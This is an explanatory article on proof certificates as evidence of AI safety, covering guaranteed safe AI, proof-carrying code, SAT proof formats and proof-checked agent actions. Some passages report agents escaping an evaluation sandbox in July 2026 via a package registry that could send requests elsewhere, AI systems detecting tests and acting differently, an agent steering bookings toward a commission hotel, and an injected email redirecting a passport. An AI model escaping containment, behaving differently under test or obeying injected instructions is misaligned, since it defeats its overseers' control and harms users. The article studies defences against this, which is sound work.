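# Proof certificates for AI safety: portability, independent checking and trust in verifiers

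## What is a proof certificate, and why ask an AI developer for one?

A proof certificate is a finite file that records a mathematical proof in enough detail for a program to check it without searching for anything. The producer makes the file, and the recipient runs the checking program and decides whether to rely on the result. Computer scientists have used such files since the 1990s to confirm the answers of complicated algorithms. Asking AI developers for them is a newer and more ambitious idea. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want the developer of a sufficiently dangerous system to supply strong, quantified evidence that the system keeps within stated limits. Ideally, this evidence would be a proof that a regulator or a rival could check without trusting the developer's reasoning.

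The value of such a proof depends on what the recipient still has to trust after the check. The terms for discussing this are easiest to define with an example small enough to work through by hand.

### A claim, its proof and the check

The claim that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 can be stated formally, in a language with fixed rules that leave nothing open to interpretation. The formal statement has three parts: 18 divides 252, 18 divides 198, and no number larger than 18 divides both. The third part can be proved without searching through the larger numbers, because 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18.

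That argument is a proof, and the producer only has to send the pair (4, −5) with the answer. The recipient's program multiplies, subtracts, confirms that 18 goes into 252 fourteen times and into 198 eleven times, and accepts the answer. If the producer had sent (4, −6), the result would have been −180 and the program would have rejected the pair.

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) uses the greatest common divisor to explain certifying algorithms, which deliver with every answer a "witness" that the answer is right. An extended form of Euclid's algorithm finds the witness numbers, 4 and −5, while computing the divisor. The recipient runs a proof checker, a program that examines a finished certificate and accepts or rejects it. A verifier, which is usually much larger, searches for a proof or a counterexample and reports a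 verdict.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted certificate to guarantee that its claim is true. Here it consists of the checking program, the compiler and machine used to run it, and the short argument that a pair of numbers passing the test proves the claim. It does not include the program that found the pair.

Most safety claims have no such shortcut, so their certificates have to spell out a derivation step by step. People usually write these derivations in a proof assistant, a program that combines a formal language with extensive automation. Its verdict depends on its kernel, the part that checks every proof step. In Isabelle/HOL, the assistant that Alkassar and colleagues used, the kernel provides a small number of rules for constructing theorems, and every procedure, however sophisticated, has to use them. The Rocq Prover (formerly Coq)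 works differently, according to its manual. The user's commands build a "proof term", an expression whose type corresponds to the theorem, and the kernel checks that the term has that type. The design follows what the manual calls the de Bruijn criterion, that the trusted code should be small and well delimited however complicated the rest becomes. Lean, another proof assistant, lets users export finished proof terms. According to *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals, others can then check the terms without trusting the code behind Lean's higher-level features.

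### Why checking is easier than finding

Checking an answer can be much simpler than finding it. Alkassar and colleagues report an example from LEDA, a widely used library of graph algorithms. One of its harder algorithms pairs up as many points of a network as possible along its links. The algorithm's description and code fill 15 pages, while the checker for its answers fits on one. The gap between finding and checking is even wider for proofs in general. Nobody knows in advance how long it will take to find a proof, or whether one exists, but the size of a certificate limits how long it takes to check. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the difference between finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that it is a needle, and they estimate that a checker needs a few hundred lines of code.

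Some of this depends on how the certificate is designed. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) repeats the advice that checking time should ideally grow only in proportion to the size of what the checker reads. It also describes a trade-off in the certificates produced by SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Early certificates were very easy to check but hard to produce, whereas modern ones are easy to produce but take more work to check.

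Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, model an AI producing proofs as a loop in which a statistical proposer offers candidates and a deductive component checks them. They prove that whenever the loop returns "yes", the answer is correct, however the proposer arrived at the candidate. A better proposer changes only which candidates arrive first. The recipient therefore doesn't need to know whether the developer is skilled or honest, or how many attempts a language model took to find the proof.

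The same theorem also shows that, for the kinds of problem that matter here, a loop that stops after a fixed budget will miss the answer in infinitely many cases where one exists. A producer who fails to find a proof has therefore shown neither that the system is unsafe nor that no proof exists.

The checker remains part of the trusted computing base, and even a short one can be wrong. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to formally verify LEDA's one-page checker, they found that it never tested whether the proposed pairs were actually links in the network. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), which concerns the same library, points out that an error goes unnoticed only if an algorithm gives a wrong answer and the checker also misses the flaw in its certificate. That is reassuring when mistakes are honest, but a producer who wants a false claim accepted can find the checker's fault first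 and design a certificate that exploits it.

### Tests, proofs and invariants

The pair (4, −5) proves that one answer is correct. Someone who plans to rely on a program usually also wants to know that it never gives a wrong answer, whatever the input. Kang and Kim describe the difference in terms of logical form. One example is enough to prove a Σ1 statement, which is that some case exists, but no finite list of favourable cases can prove a Π1 statement, which is about every case.

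"This program can be broken" is a Σ1 statement and "this program is safe" is a Π1 statement, so an attacker needs only one success, while a defender's clean record proves little. One example is the breach of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left an isolated evaluation environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The environment had passed its tests, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

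Tests can still support a statistical estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles. This is generous, because a car with a true rate of one failure per million miles would complete a million miles without failing more than a third of the time. The estimate also holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues also raise two worries about AI systems that do not apply to cars. An adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and the system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

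Kang and Kim grant that somebody could in principle test everything a real computer can do, because its memory is finite. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and checking every state it can reach would amount to a proof. But three hundred bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and real machines have billions of bits.

A proof covers all the cases without visiting them, and the usual device is an invariant, a property that stays true throughout every run. Euclid's algorithm shows how. The program holds two numbers, *p* and *q*, which start out as the inputs *a* and *b*, both positive. As long as *q* is not zero, it replaces *p* by *q*, and *q* by the remainder of dividing the old *p* by the old *q*. When *q* reaches zero it outputs *p*. On 252 and 198 it passes through (198, 54), (54, 36) and (36, 18) to (18, 0). The bad state is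 one in which *q* is zero and *p* is not the greatest common divisor of the inputs. The invariant is that *p* and *q* have exactly the same common divisors as *a* and *b*, and it has to meet three conditions:

- It holds at the start, because *p* and *q* then are *a* and *b*.
- Every step preserves it. The remainder is *p* minus some multiple of *q*, so whatever divides both *p* and *q* divides the remainder too, and whatever divides both *q* and the remainder divides *p*.
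- It excludes the bad state. Every number divides zero, so once *q* is zero the common divisors are simply the divisors of *p*, and the largest of those is *p* itself.

(A full proof also records that *p* stays positive.) Each condition concerns a single state or step, and together they cover every input and runs of any length, by induction on the number of steps. A certificate for the program would state the invariant and give a derivation for each condition, and a checker could go through it in a moment. The claim does not cover whether the program finishes, so a program that ran forever without answering would also satisfy it. Similarly, an AI system that did nothing would satisfy most safety specifications.

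No general method can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. This follows from Turing's theorem that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, although Kang and Kim note that some safe programs have no such proof in a given theory. They conclude that engineers building systems that contain AI agents should plan for the proof from the start.

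Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, did something similar for PocketFlow, a small framework through which a language model takes actions such as reading files or calling other services. They treated the model as a procedure that may return any action, and proved that for every possible sequence of actions the framework emits only events that a stated policy allows. They did not try to prove anything about the model itself. The core of the argument is an initial-state lemma and an inductive-step lemma, as in the Euclid example.

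The trusted base consists of the policy, the definitions that link the abstract description to the concrete one, a small piece of connecting code, and the verifier and compiler of Dafny, the programming language used for the proof. It does not include the model, its training or its prompts. A recipient therefore relies on the Dafny verifier, a large tool that searches for proofs, which is a weaker position than holding a certificate that a small checker can confirm. The result also doesn't cover anything that depends on the meaning of the model's words, such as whether it tells the truth.

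### From an accepted proof to a safe system

Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before a proof accepted by the checker shows that the deployed system is safe. The proof itself establishes none of them.

- The checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only genuine derivations. (Kang and Kim call it the verifier.) LEDA's matching checker failed this condition.
- The theory in which the proof is written, its axioms and rules of inference, is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, false safety claims included, and no theory strong enough for this work can prove its own consistency.
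- The mathematical definitions are adequate, so that the formal statement says what the recipient means by safety. If the specification for Euclid's program had asked only for *a* common divisor, a program that always answers 1 would have earned a perfectly valid certificate.
- The "schema" is adequate. This is their word for what ties each symbol in the mathematical model to something in the deployed system.

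The schema is the least familiar of the four. The proof about Euclid's algorithm covers whole numbers of any size. A deployed version that keeps only the lowest 32 bits of each input would treat 4,294,967,302 as 6. It would then return 3 as the greatest common divisor of 4,294,967,302 and 9, when the right answer is 1. The proof is still correct, but it describes a different program from the one deployed.

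Kang and Kim attribute the July escape to a mismatch between the modelled environment and the real one. The tests had treated the environment's package registry as a channel for fetching software, but the actual registry could also be made to send requests to other servers. A safety proof about the modelled registry would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. Moon and Varshney explicitly assume in their own proof that every external effect available to the agent passes through the interface they modelled.

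Many proofs can share one checker, one theory and one library of definitions, so scrutiny of these accumulates. But the schema has to be right for each deployed system separately, and an adversary can test it on that system.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices must meet strict safety standards before use. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI developers should carry a similar burden of proof above some threshold of risk or capability. Their framework has three components: a safety specification, a world model, and a verifier that supplies "an auditable proof certificate" that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

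The specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the system's outputs change its surroundings. Without it, a specification can cover only inputs and outputs. One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins and to accept useful ones. Applying this rule requires a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

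The model does not have to be complete. Where people are involved, it can allow for a range of possible behaviours, and the proof must hold for each of them. The verifier then finds a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The recipient can check the resulting certificate with a sound checker, so they do not have to trust the verifier.

"Relative to the model" is a serious qualification, and the authors quantify it. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we can be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident in a policy proved safe for *n* steps. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, that lower bound is about 90% over a hundred steps and 37% over a thousand. Whether anyone can build good enough models and proofs for frontier AI systems is a separate dispute.

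The paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and does not insist on a full proof. The lower levels are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated tools that generate inputs designed to cause failures. At levels 6 and 7, the evaluation is guaranteed to cover every possible input if it runs forever. At level 8, the evaluator also knows how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the case where that bound is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for humans to read.

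The paper calls for level 8 or above for strong guarantees and considers level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since people then need to understand only the checker. Its definition of a guaranteed safe system is more lenient. It also admits an asymptotic guarantee, which is a promise about the value an estimate would converge to given unlimited computation. Such a promise includes no finite object that settles the question, so a system can be guaranteed safe in the paper's sense without a proof certificate. A bound on the probability of failure can come with a certificate, because "the probability of failure in this model is below one in a million" is itself a formal statement that can be proved.

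The proof may also be about a single output rather than the AI system that produced it, just as the pair (4, −5) can be used to check one answer but not the program behind it. In that case, the proof goes first to software that sits between the AI and the world and lets an output through only after approval.

Dalrymple and colleagues envisage the people receiving a certificate as regulators and outside observers, who could read the specification and assumptions and dispute them before accepting any conclusion. They also mention parties that have little trust in each other. They argue that nuclear treaties were ratified in large part because each side could verify that the others were not using their nuclear activities for military purposes. A certificate might similarly help such parties reach agreements on AI if they had all read the specification and could all check the certificate against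 it.

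## How can a recipient check a program it does not trust?

Operating systems sometimes have to run code written by strangers. For example, a network monitoring tool may install a packet filter, a small routine that inspects each incoming network packet and selects those the tool needs. The filter runs fastest inside the operating system, but a faulty or malicious filter could overwrite anything in memory there. In the mid-1990s, the usual protections were to interpret the filter instruction by instruction, insert a check before each memory access, or accept only filters written in a safe programming language. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that the filter's author send a proof of its safety along with it, an approach the paper called proof-carrying code. (The kernel in the title is the core of an operating system, not of a proof assistant.)

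### The protocol

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. This includes a condition generator, which is a program that turns a piece of code into a logical formula, and the axioms and rules that a proof may use. It also includes a precondition, which states what the recipient guarantees at the moment the code starts.
2. The producer writes the code, computes its formula, proves the formula, and sends the code and proof in one file.
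3. The recipient takes the code out of the file and computes the formula again with its own generator.
4. The recipient checks that the enclosed proof is a proof of that formula.
5. If it is, the recipient runs the code as often as it likes, with no further checks.

The third step ties the proof to the program. The recipient never relies on the producer's description of what the proof shows, so a valid proof about a different program is useless.

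Suppose a host keeps an array *A* with ten entries, numbered 0 to 9. Its policy is that outside code may read *A*[*k*] only if *k* is between 0 and 9, and its precondition is that a variable *i* holds a number from 0 to 9 when the code starts. A producer sends this routine, which fetches the entry after *i*:

1. *j* := *i* + 1
2. if *j* ≥ 10, stop
3. *x* := *A*[*j*]
4. stop

The condition generator works backwards from the last line. At each line it computes what must be true just before that line for the rest of the run to be safe.

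- Line 4 cannot do any harm, so its condition is simply "true".
- Line 3 reads the array, so its condition is 0 ≤ *j* < 10.
- Line 2 lets the run continue only when *j* is below 10. Its condition is: if *j* < 10, then 0 ≤ *j* < 10.
- Line 1 gives *j* the value *i* + 1, so the generator substitutes that value: if *i* + 1 < 10, then 0 ≤ *i* + 1 < 10.

With the precondition added, the producer must prove that for every *i* from 0 to 9, if *i* + 1 < 10, then 0 ≤ *i* + 1 < 10. Since *i* is at least 0, so is *i* + 1, and *i* + 1 < 10 is already assumed. The recipient's checker confirms these steps without running the routine.

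Necula and Lee's generator applies rules of this kind to machine instructions for the DEC Alpha, a processor of the time. To justify the rules, they imagine a version of the processor that tests every memory access and gets stuck at a forbidden one. Their safety theorem is that if the formula is provable, the imaginary processor never gets stuck. The real processor has no such tests, but when the formula is provable it behaves the same way, because none of the tests would have failed.

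The policy can specify more than a range of addresses. In one example, a program may change a word in a system table only if the tag stored next to it is not zero. Checking the proof for a seven-instruction program that follows this rule took 1.4 milliseconds. The checker was about five pages of C. As in the Rocq Prover, checking a proof amounts to checking a type.

### What happens if someone tampers with the file?

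An attacker who intercepts the array routine could delete line 2. The recipient's generator would then produce a different formula: 0 ≤ *i* + 1 < 10 for every *i* from 0 to 9. This is false when *i* is 9, so no proof of it exists. The enclosed proof fails because it uses an assumption that the new formula does not contain.

The attacker could instead change the 10 in line 2 to a 5. The new formula is true, but the old proof doesn't prove it, so the recipient rejects the file unless the attacker supplies a new proof. If the attacker does, the recipient accepts a routine that ignores half the array but never reads outside it.

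An attacker can also change the code without changing the formula. If the attacker adds a line that increases *x* by one after the array access, the original proof still passes, and the recipient will not notice that the routine now returns wrong values.

Necula and Lee conclude that any tampering is either detected or harmless, but "harmless" means only that the code still meets the policy. A recipient who needs the right value of *x* has to put that requirement in the policy or find out who sent the file. A digital signature shows where the code came from, but not that it is safe, because a trusted author can sign an unsafe program.

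### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters in Alpha assembly language. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but write only to the scratch area. It also banned backward jumps, and therefore loops.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
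| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times the size of the code, and a simple theorem prover found each one in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no human help. Necula and Lee then tested the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network. The proof-carrying filters ran about ten times faster than filters interpreted by the BSD Packet Filter. They were also about 25% faster than versions protected by Software Fault Isolation, which inserts checks before memory accesses, and faster than filters written in the safe part of the language Modula-3.

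The recipient checks the proof only once. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with Software Fault Isolation. This network carried a thousand packets per second, so even 28,000 packets took under half a minute.

The comparison with Software Fault Isolation is the most informative because both sides used the same hand-written assembly code. In the other two comparisons, part of the advantage came from hand-tuning rather than from the proofs.

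Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction checksum routine, which ran twice as fast as the operating system's standard version and took 3.6 milliseconds to check. This routine was harder to certify because it contains a loop. A program with a loop needs an invariant, and their system could not find one, so they wrote it by hand. They named automating proofs as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

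A partial solution was to have the compiler write the proof. If the source language guarantees memory safety, the compiler can translate the reasons for that guarantee into a proof about the machine code. Necula, Lee and others demonstrated this for Java in 1997 and 1998, according to *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Princeton University's history of a later project.

### The condition generator and Appel's reply

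Necula and Lee write that a recipient who has checked the proof can be "absolutely certain" that the code respects the policy. Appel objects in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) that this certainty depends on the condition generator. A bug in the generator means that the producer proves and the recipient checks the wrong formula, and in Cedilla Systems' implementation the generator was 23,000 lines of C.

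The array routine shows how this could happen. Suppose the host promises only that *i* is not negative, and its generator treats addition as ordinary arithmetic on whole numbers. The formula is still true and easy to prove. But if the machine stores signed 64-bit numbers and *i* is the largest of them, adding one wraps around to a huge negative number. This passes the test in line 2, and line 3 reads memory far outside the array. The proof is valid and the proof checker made no mistake. (Necula and Lee's own rules do model the wraparound.)

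Appel's foundational proof-carrying code removes the verification-condition generator. Instead, the recipient describes the processor in logic, with a formula for each instruction that relates the registers and memory before it runs to those after. The formula for a load instruction requires the address to be readable, so a load from an unreadable address has no next state. A program is safe if, wherever in memory the recipient places it, every state it can reach has a next state.

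The statement to prove is then safe(*p*), where *p* is the program itself, written as a list of numbers, so the proof is tied directly to the program. The producer now has to prove, from basic logic and arithmetic, everything that was previously built into the generator without proof, such as the rules for reasoning about instructions and types. In return, producers can use any type system they can justify, and the recipient does not have to trust it.

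In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) measured how small the trusted part could be. Theirs had 2,668 lines, including 803 lines of C code and 1,865 lines of axioms and definitions. Most of the definitions described the Sparc processor. They put the trusted part of SpecialJ, a Java system that used conventional proof-carrying code, at 36,000 lines, and that of ordinary Java virtual machines at 50,000 to 200,000. They also cited a finding that the first Java-enabled browsers averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, SpecialJ would have about twelve such bugs and the new system about one, though errors may not be equally common in lines of logic and lines of C.

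The smaller trusted base required much larger proofs. A sample proof of general lemmas about Sparc programs ran to 287,285 lines, and the main part of checking it took 9.4 seconds on a 1 GHz computer. Appel and colleagues planned for recipients to check such lemmas once and then accept short proofs that use them. Recipients still had to trust the definitions. If the 1,465 lines describing the Sparc are wrong, a valid proof does not establish that a program is safe on a real Sparc.

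The Princeton project ran from 1999 to 2005, and a 2010 paper described how its parts fit together. The project covered one source language (Standard ML), one processor and one property (memory safety).

The alternative is to keep the generator and prove it correct. Appel thought a machine-checked proof for a full-size generator would be "a daunting task". In *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues proved a generic generator correct in Isabelle/HOL and applied the result to a simple assembly language, with a policy about arithmetic overflow.

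### Proofs for AI-written code

Language models have made the producer's work much easier. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, 2025) describes an agent that proposes a proof about a program, reads Rocq's response and revises the proof until Rocq accepts it. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write a substantial correctness proof for part of a compiler. They gave it high-level guidance and occasionally explained a piece of reasoning in ordinary language.

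A few months later, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that a system called Aria proved every lemma it was given without expert help. These included the lemmas of the reglang library, of which earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight. The lemmas came from existing libraries, so people had already decided what to prove. Deciding what to prove is a large part of the work for a new program.

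A machine-checked proof of AI-written code is useful to a recipient only if the recipient controls the statement being proved. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) comes close to the original protocol. A human set the goals and reviewed the specifications, while AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. Nobody reviewed the code or proofs, and the researchers accepted them only because a proof assistant or a verified checker did.

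*SWE-Proof* (2026) is a benchmark that asks language models to fix real software problems with machine-checked proofs. It also used models to generate the specifications and axioms, and accepted them only after a series of checks. That may be good enough for a benchmark, but a recipient who took the specification from the same source as the code would learn only that the two agree. A producer who was free to add axioms could also add contradictory ones, which would make it possible to prove anything.

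The proof also has to be about the code that will run. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) use a language model to translate Python programs into WhyML, a language designed for verification, and then use automated provers to check the translation against a specification. They tried this on ten programs. If the model leaves out an awkward case while translating, the proof can succeed even though the Python program is wrong. Necula and Lee avoided this problem by computing the formula from the machine code itself.

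### Proofs for an agent's actions

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the protocol to single actions. To make a payment or send a document, an AI agent must attach a Lean proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock works out what the proof must show, based on the contract, a description of the tool and the information the agent can see. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

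In one example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent. The contract caps spending at €2,000, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the statement that the booking meets the contract is false and no proof of it can succeed. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and that attempt fails too. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the malicious email. When the agent finds a hotel rated 8 for €900, the proof succeeds.

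The contract works like the invariant in Euclid's algorithm, except that the agent proves each step as it goes. Moon and Varshney instead proved in advance that PocketFlow enforces its policy for every possible sequence of actions. With a proof for each step, the parties don't have to work out beforehand which actions are safe in which situations. The agent can spend the budget in any amounts and any order, as long as it proves that each payment keeps the total within the limit.

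In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the host intercepts each tool call, gathers the relevant facts from its own records and decides whether the policy allows the call, so the agent does not have to prove anything. A message claiming that the customer has already approved a refund therefore has no effect on the decision. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that systems that make this decision themselves can enforce only rules simple enough to decide when the call is made. That limitation is real, but their travel contract doesn't illustrate it, because a program could enforce all three conditions by adding up payments and looking up a recipient and a rating. Proofs would be worth the extra effort for conditions that are harder to decide.

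The family still has to trust the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools. If a booking service adds a fee that its description leaves out, the agent can exceed the budget even though its proof is valid. The hotel ratings come from an AI model that both parties chose in advance, and the contract treats them as true.

Some recent uses of "proof-carrying" do not involve proofs in this sense. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), a certificate is a bundle of records about an action, including approvals and receipts from the software that ran it. The records can help an auditor reconstruct what happened, but they do not contain a derivation that the action was safe.

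### Programs with a neural network inside

A neural network's behaviour comes from training, so its code shows little about what it will do. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) proposes a way to prove properties of ordinary programs that contain neural networks. The paper uses "proof-carrying" broadly, for languages and environments that keep a program and its proofs together so that the proofs always match the program.

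Her example is a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. A network *f* controls its acceleration. The surrounding software includes a function *e*, which scales the measured distance and speed to the range the network expects, and a function *u*, which turns the network's output back into an acceleration. The rest of the program is *s*. The proof has three parts:

- The network *f* has some property Ξ.
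- For any network *g* with property Ξ, the combination of *e*, *g* and *u* has a property Φ, stated in real units.
- For any controller *h* with property Φ, the whole program *s*(*h*) has the safety property Ψ.

Here Ψ is the property that the cars never collide. If the rear car is closing in at speed *v* and can brake at rate *B*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*B* to match the speed of the car in front. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. Φ is the rule that the controller brakes at rate *B* or harder whenever the gap is larger than this distance. This is a toy rule, since a real car would not brake all the time, but it guarantees that the gap never closes. Ξ is the same rule in the network's scaled numbers.

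Only the first part depends on the particular network. The other two hold for any network with the required property, so engineers who retrain the network have to redo only the first proof. That proof may not exist, because training on examples does not guarantee that the network satisfies the property everywhere. Komendantskaya therefore discusses turning the property into a training objective, which makes the network more likely to satisfy it.

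The three parts need different tools. Proof assistants are poor at proving facts about the numerical behaviour of networks, and specialised network verifiers cannot express facts about whole programs. Komendantskaya presents a language called Vehicle as a first step. A developer writes the property once, and Vehicle translates it for both kinds of tool. When she wrote, it supported one verifier, Marabou, and one proof assistant, Agda. The car example also involves differential equations, for which she points to KeYmaera X, another prover, which Vehicle did not yet support.

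## What makes a certificate portable?

When Komendantskaya described Vehicle, anyone who wanted to check a proof made with it needed both Marabou and Agda. Most formal proofs have a similar limitation. They work inside the software that produced them, and often only in one version of it. A portable certificate is one that recipients can check with software they chose or wrote themselves, perhaps long after the producer has moved on to other tools. It has to meet five requirements:

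- Public documentation defines both the syntax of the format and its meaning. Otherwise two checkers can read the same file as two different proofs.
- The recipient has the exact statement, with every definition and axiom it depends on. A checker can do nothing with "the controller is safe" until somebody defines "safe".
- Each step is small enough to check without searching. Search makes a checker larger and harder to trust, and it may run out of time on a correct proof.
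- The check does not depend on the version of the producer's software or on trusting the output of compiled code.
- The file is small enough to send and store.

These requirements conflict, mainly because smaller steps make larger files. The conflict is clearest in SAT solver certificates, which have existed for more than twenty years and can be enormous.

### Checking an LRAT proof by hand

A SAT solver receives a formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. If the solver finds values that satisfy every clause, anyone can check them. Engineers usually hope that no such values exist, because their formula describes an attack or a failure they want to rule out, but that answer needs a proof.

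*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT, a format for such proofs. Here is a formula with three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*. Its file numbers them 1, 2 and 3, uses a minus sign for "not" and ends each clause with 0.

| Clause | Meaning | Line in the formula file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* or *y* | `1 2 0` |
| 2 | *x* or not *y* | `1 -2 0` |
| 3 | not *x* or *z* | `-1 3 0` |
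| 4 | not *x* or not *z* | `-1 -3 0` |

The proof that no values satisfy all four clauses has two lines: `5 1 0 1 2 0` and `6 0 5 3 4 0`.

In the first line, 5 is the number of a new clause. The clause itself runs up to the first 0, so it is just "*x*". The remaining numbers, 1 and 2, are hints that tell the checker which clauses to look at and in what order. The checker proceeds as follows:

1. It assumes that the new clause is false, so *x* is false.
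2. It looks up clause 1, "*x* or *y*". Since *x* is false, *y* must be true.
3. It looks up clause 2, "*x* or not *y*". Both alternatives are false, which is a contradiction. So *x* must be true, and the checker adds clause 5.

The second line has nothing between the 6 and the first 0, so the new clause is empty. A clause with no alternatives cannot be true. This time the checker has nothing to assume. Clause 5 makes *x* true, clause 3 then makes *z* true, and both alternatives in clause 4 are then false. The four clauses lead to a contradiction, so no values satisfy them.

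The producer had to include the first line. None of the original clauses has only one alternative, so without clause 5 the checker would have no clause to start from.

The checker makes no choices. If the first line were `5 1 0 1 3 0`, it would assume that *x* is false, find that clause 3 is already true, and reject the proof. It would reject the proof even though *x* does follow from the formula, because repairing the hint would require a search.

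LRAT also has lines that delete clauses. For example, `5 d 1 2 0` after the first line would remove clauses 1 and 2, which the rest of the proof does not use. Deletion saves memory and is always safe because removing a condition cannot create a contradiction.

The last kind of line adds a clause that does not follow from the formula but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Solvers use these lines to introduce a new variable as an abbreviation, or to skip cases that mirror one another. Adding the clause is safe because any values that satisfy the formula but not the clause can be made to satisfy both by changing one variable. To confirm this, the checker must examine every clause that the change could make false, and the line must give hints for each.

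An LRAT file does not contain the formula. Its predecessor, GRIT, included the original clauses, so checkers had to verify that these clauses occurred in the problem. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues left them out, so the recipient supplies the formula, much as the recipient in Necula and Lee's protocol computes it. The proof therefore only works with the formula's clauses in their original order. Swapping clauses 2 and 3 in the example would make the checker reject the first line.

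Even a format this simple needs precise documentation. The AI agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* wrote two LRAT checkers, and tests on thousands of cases found six differences in how they read their input. The project then adopted a single binding grammar for formula files. Elsewhere in the project, a reviewer created a symbol that two programs split up differently, so the system accepted a false claim.

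### What it costs to leave out the hints

DRAT, an older format for SAT proofs, omits the hints. The DRAT version of the example is two lines, `1 0` and `0`, which take up 6 bytes including line breaks, compared with 24 for the LRAT version.

A DRAT checker that reads `1 0` also assumes that *x* is false, but it has to search for the clauses that produce the contradiction. This is trivial with four clauses, but Cruz-Filipe and colleagues explain that with millions, a single line may require the checker to work out thousands of forced values.

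In *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication*, Baek, Carneiro and Heule (2021) estimate that checking a DRAT proof typically takes about twice as long as solving the problem, while checking an LRAT proof takes negligible time. But DRAT proofs are much easier to produce, because a solver can write each clause to the file as soon as it learns it. LRAT also requires hints, which for some inferences are complicated and take a lot of computation to work out. That work is wasted if the formula turns out to be satisfiable.

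A separate program can add the hints later. DRAT-trim, for example, checks a DRAT proof and writes an LRAT version. The recipient doesn't need to trust this program, because the LRAT checker will catch its mistakes. Baek and colleagues proposed FRAT, a compromise in which solvers supply hints where they can and a converter fills in the rest. Compared with DRAT, this reduced median conversion time by more than 84% and median peak memory by more than 94%. Some solvers, including CaDiCaL, can now write LRAT directly. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) cites results in which checking CaDiCaL's LRAT proofs took less time than solving.

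### A 200-terabyte proof

The best-known large certificate is for a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The problem is whether the numbers from 1 to *n* can be coloured red and blue so that no triple has only one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A colouring proves that it is possible up to 7,824, and anyone can check it in a second. To prove that it is impossible up to 7,825, they divided the problem into a million cases and had a SAT solver refute each one.

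| What the producer stores | Size | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| DRAT proofs for all cases | almost 200 TB | check them (about 16,000 CPU hours) |
| The same proofs, compressed | 14 TB | decompress and check them |
| Only a description of how to divide the cases further | 68 GB | regenerate the proofs (about 13,000 CPU hours), then check them |

Heule and colleagues published the 68-gigabyte version because they thought regenerating the proofs would be less of a burden than downloading many terabytes. But these files are not strictly a proof certificate, because the recipient has to search for the proofs again. The recipient needs a working solver to do this, but does not have to trust it.

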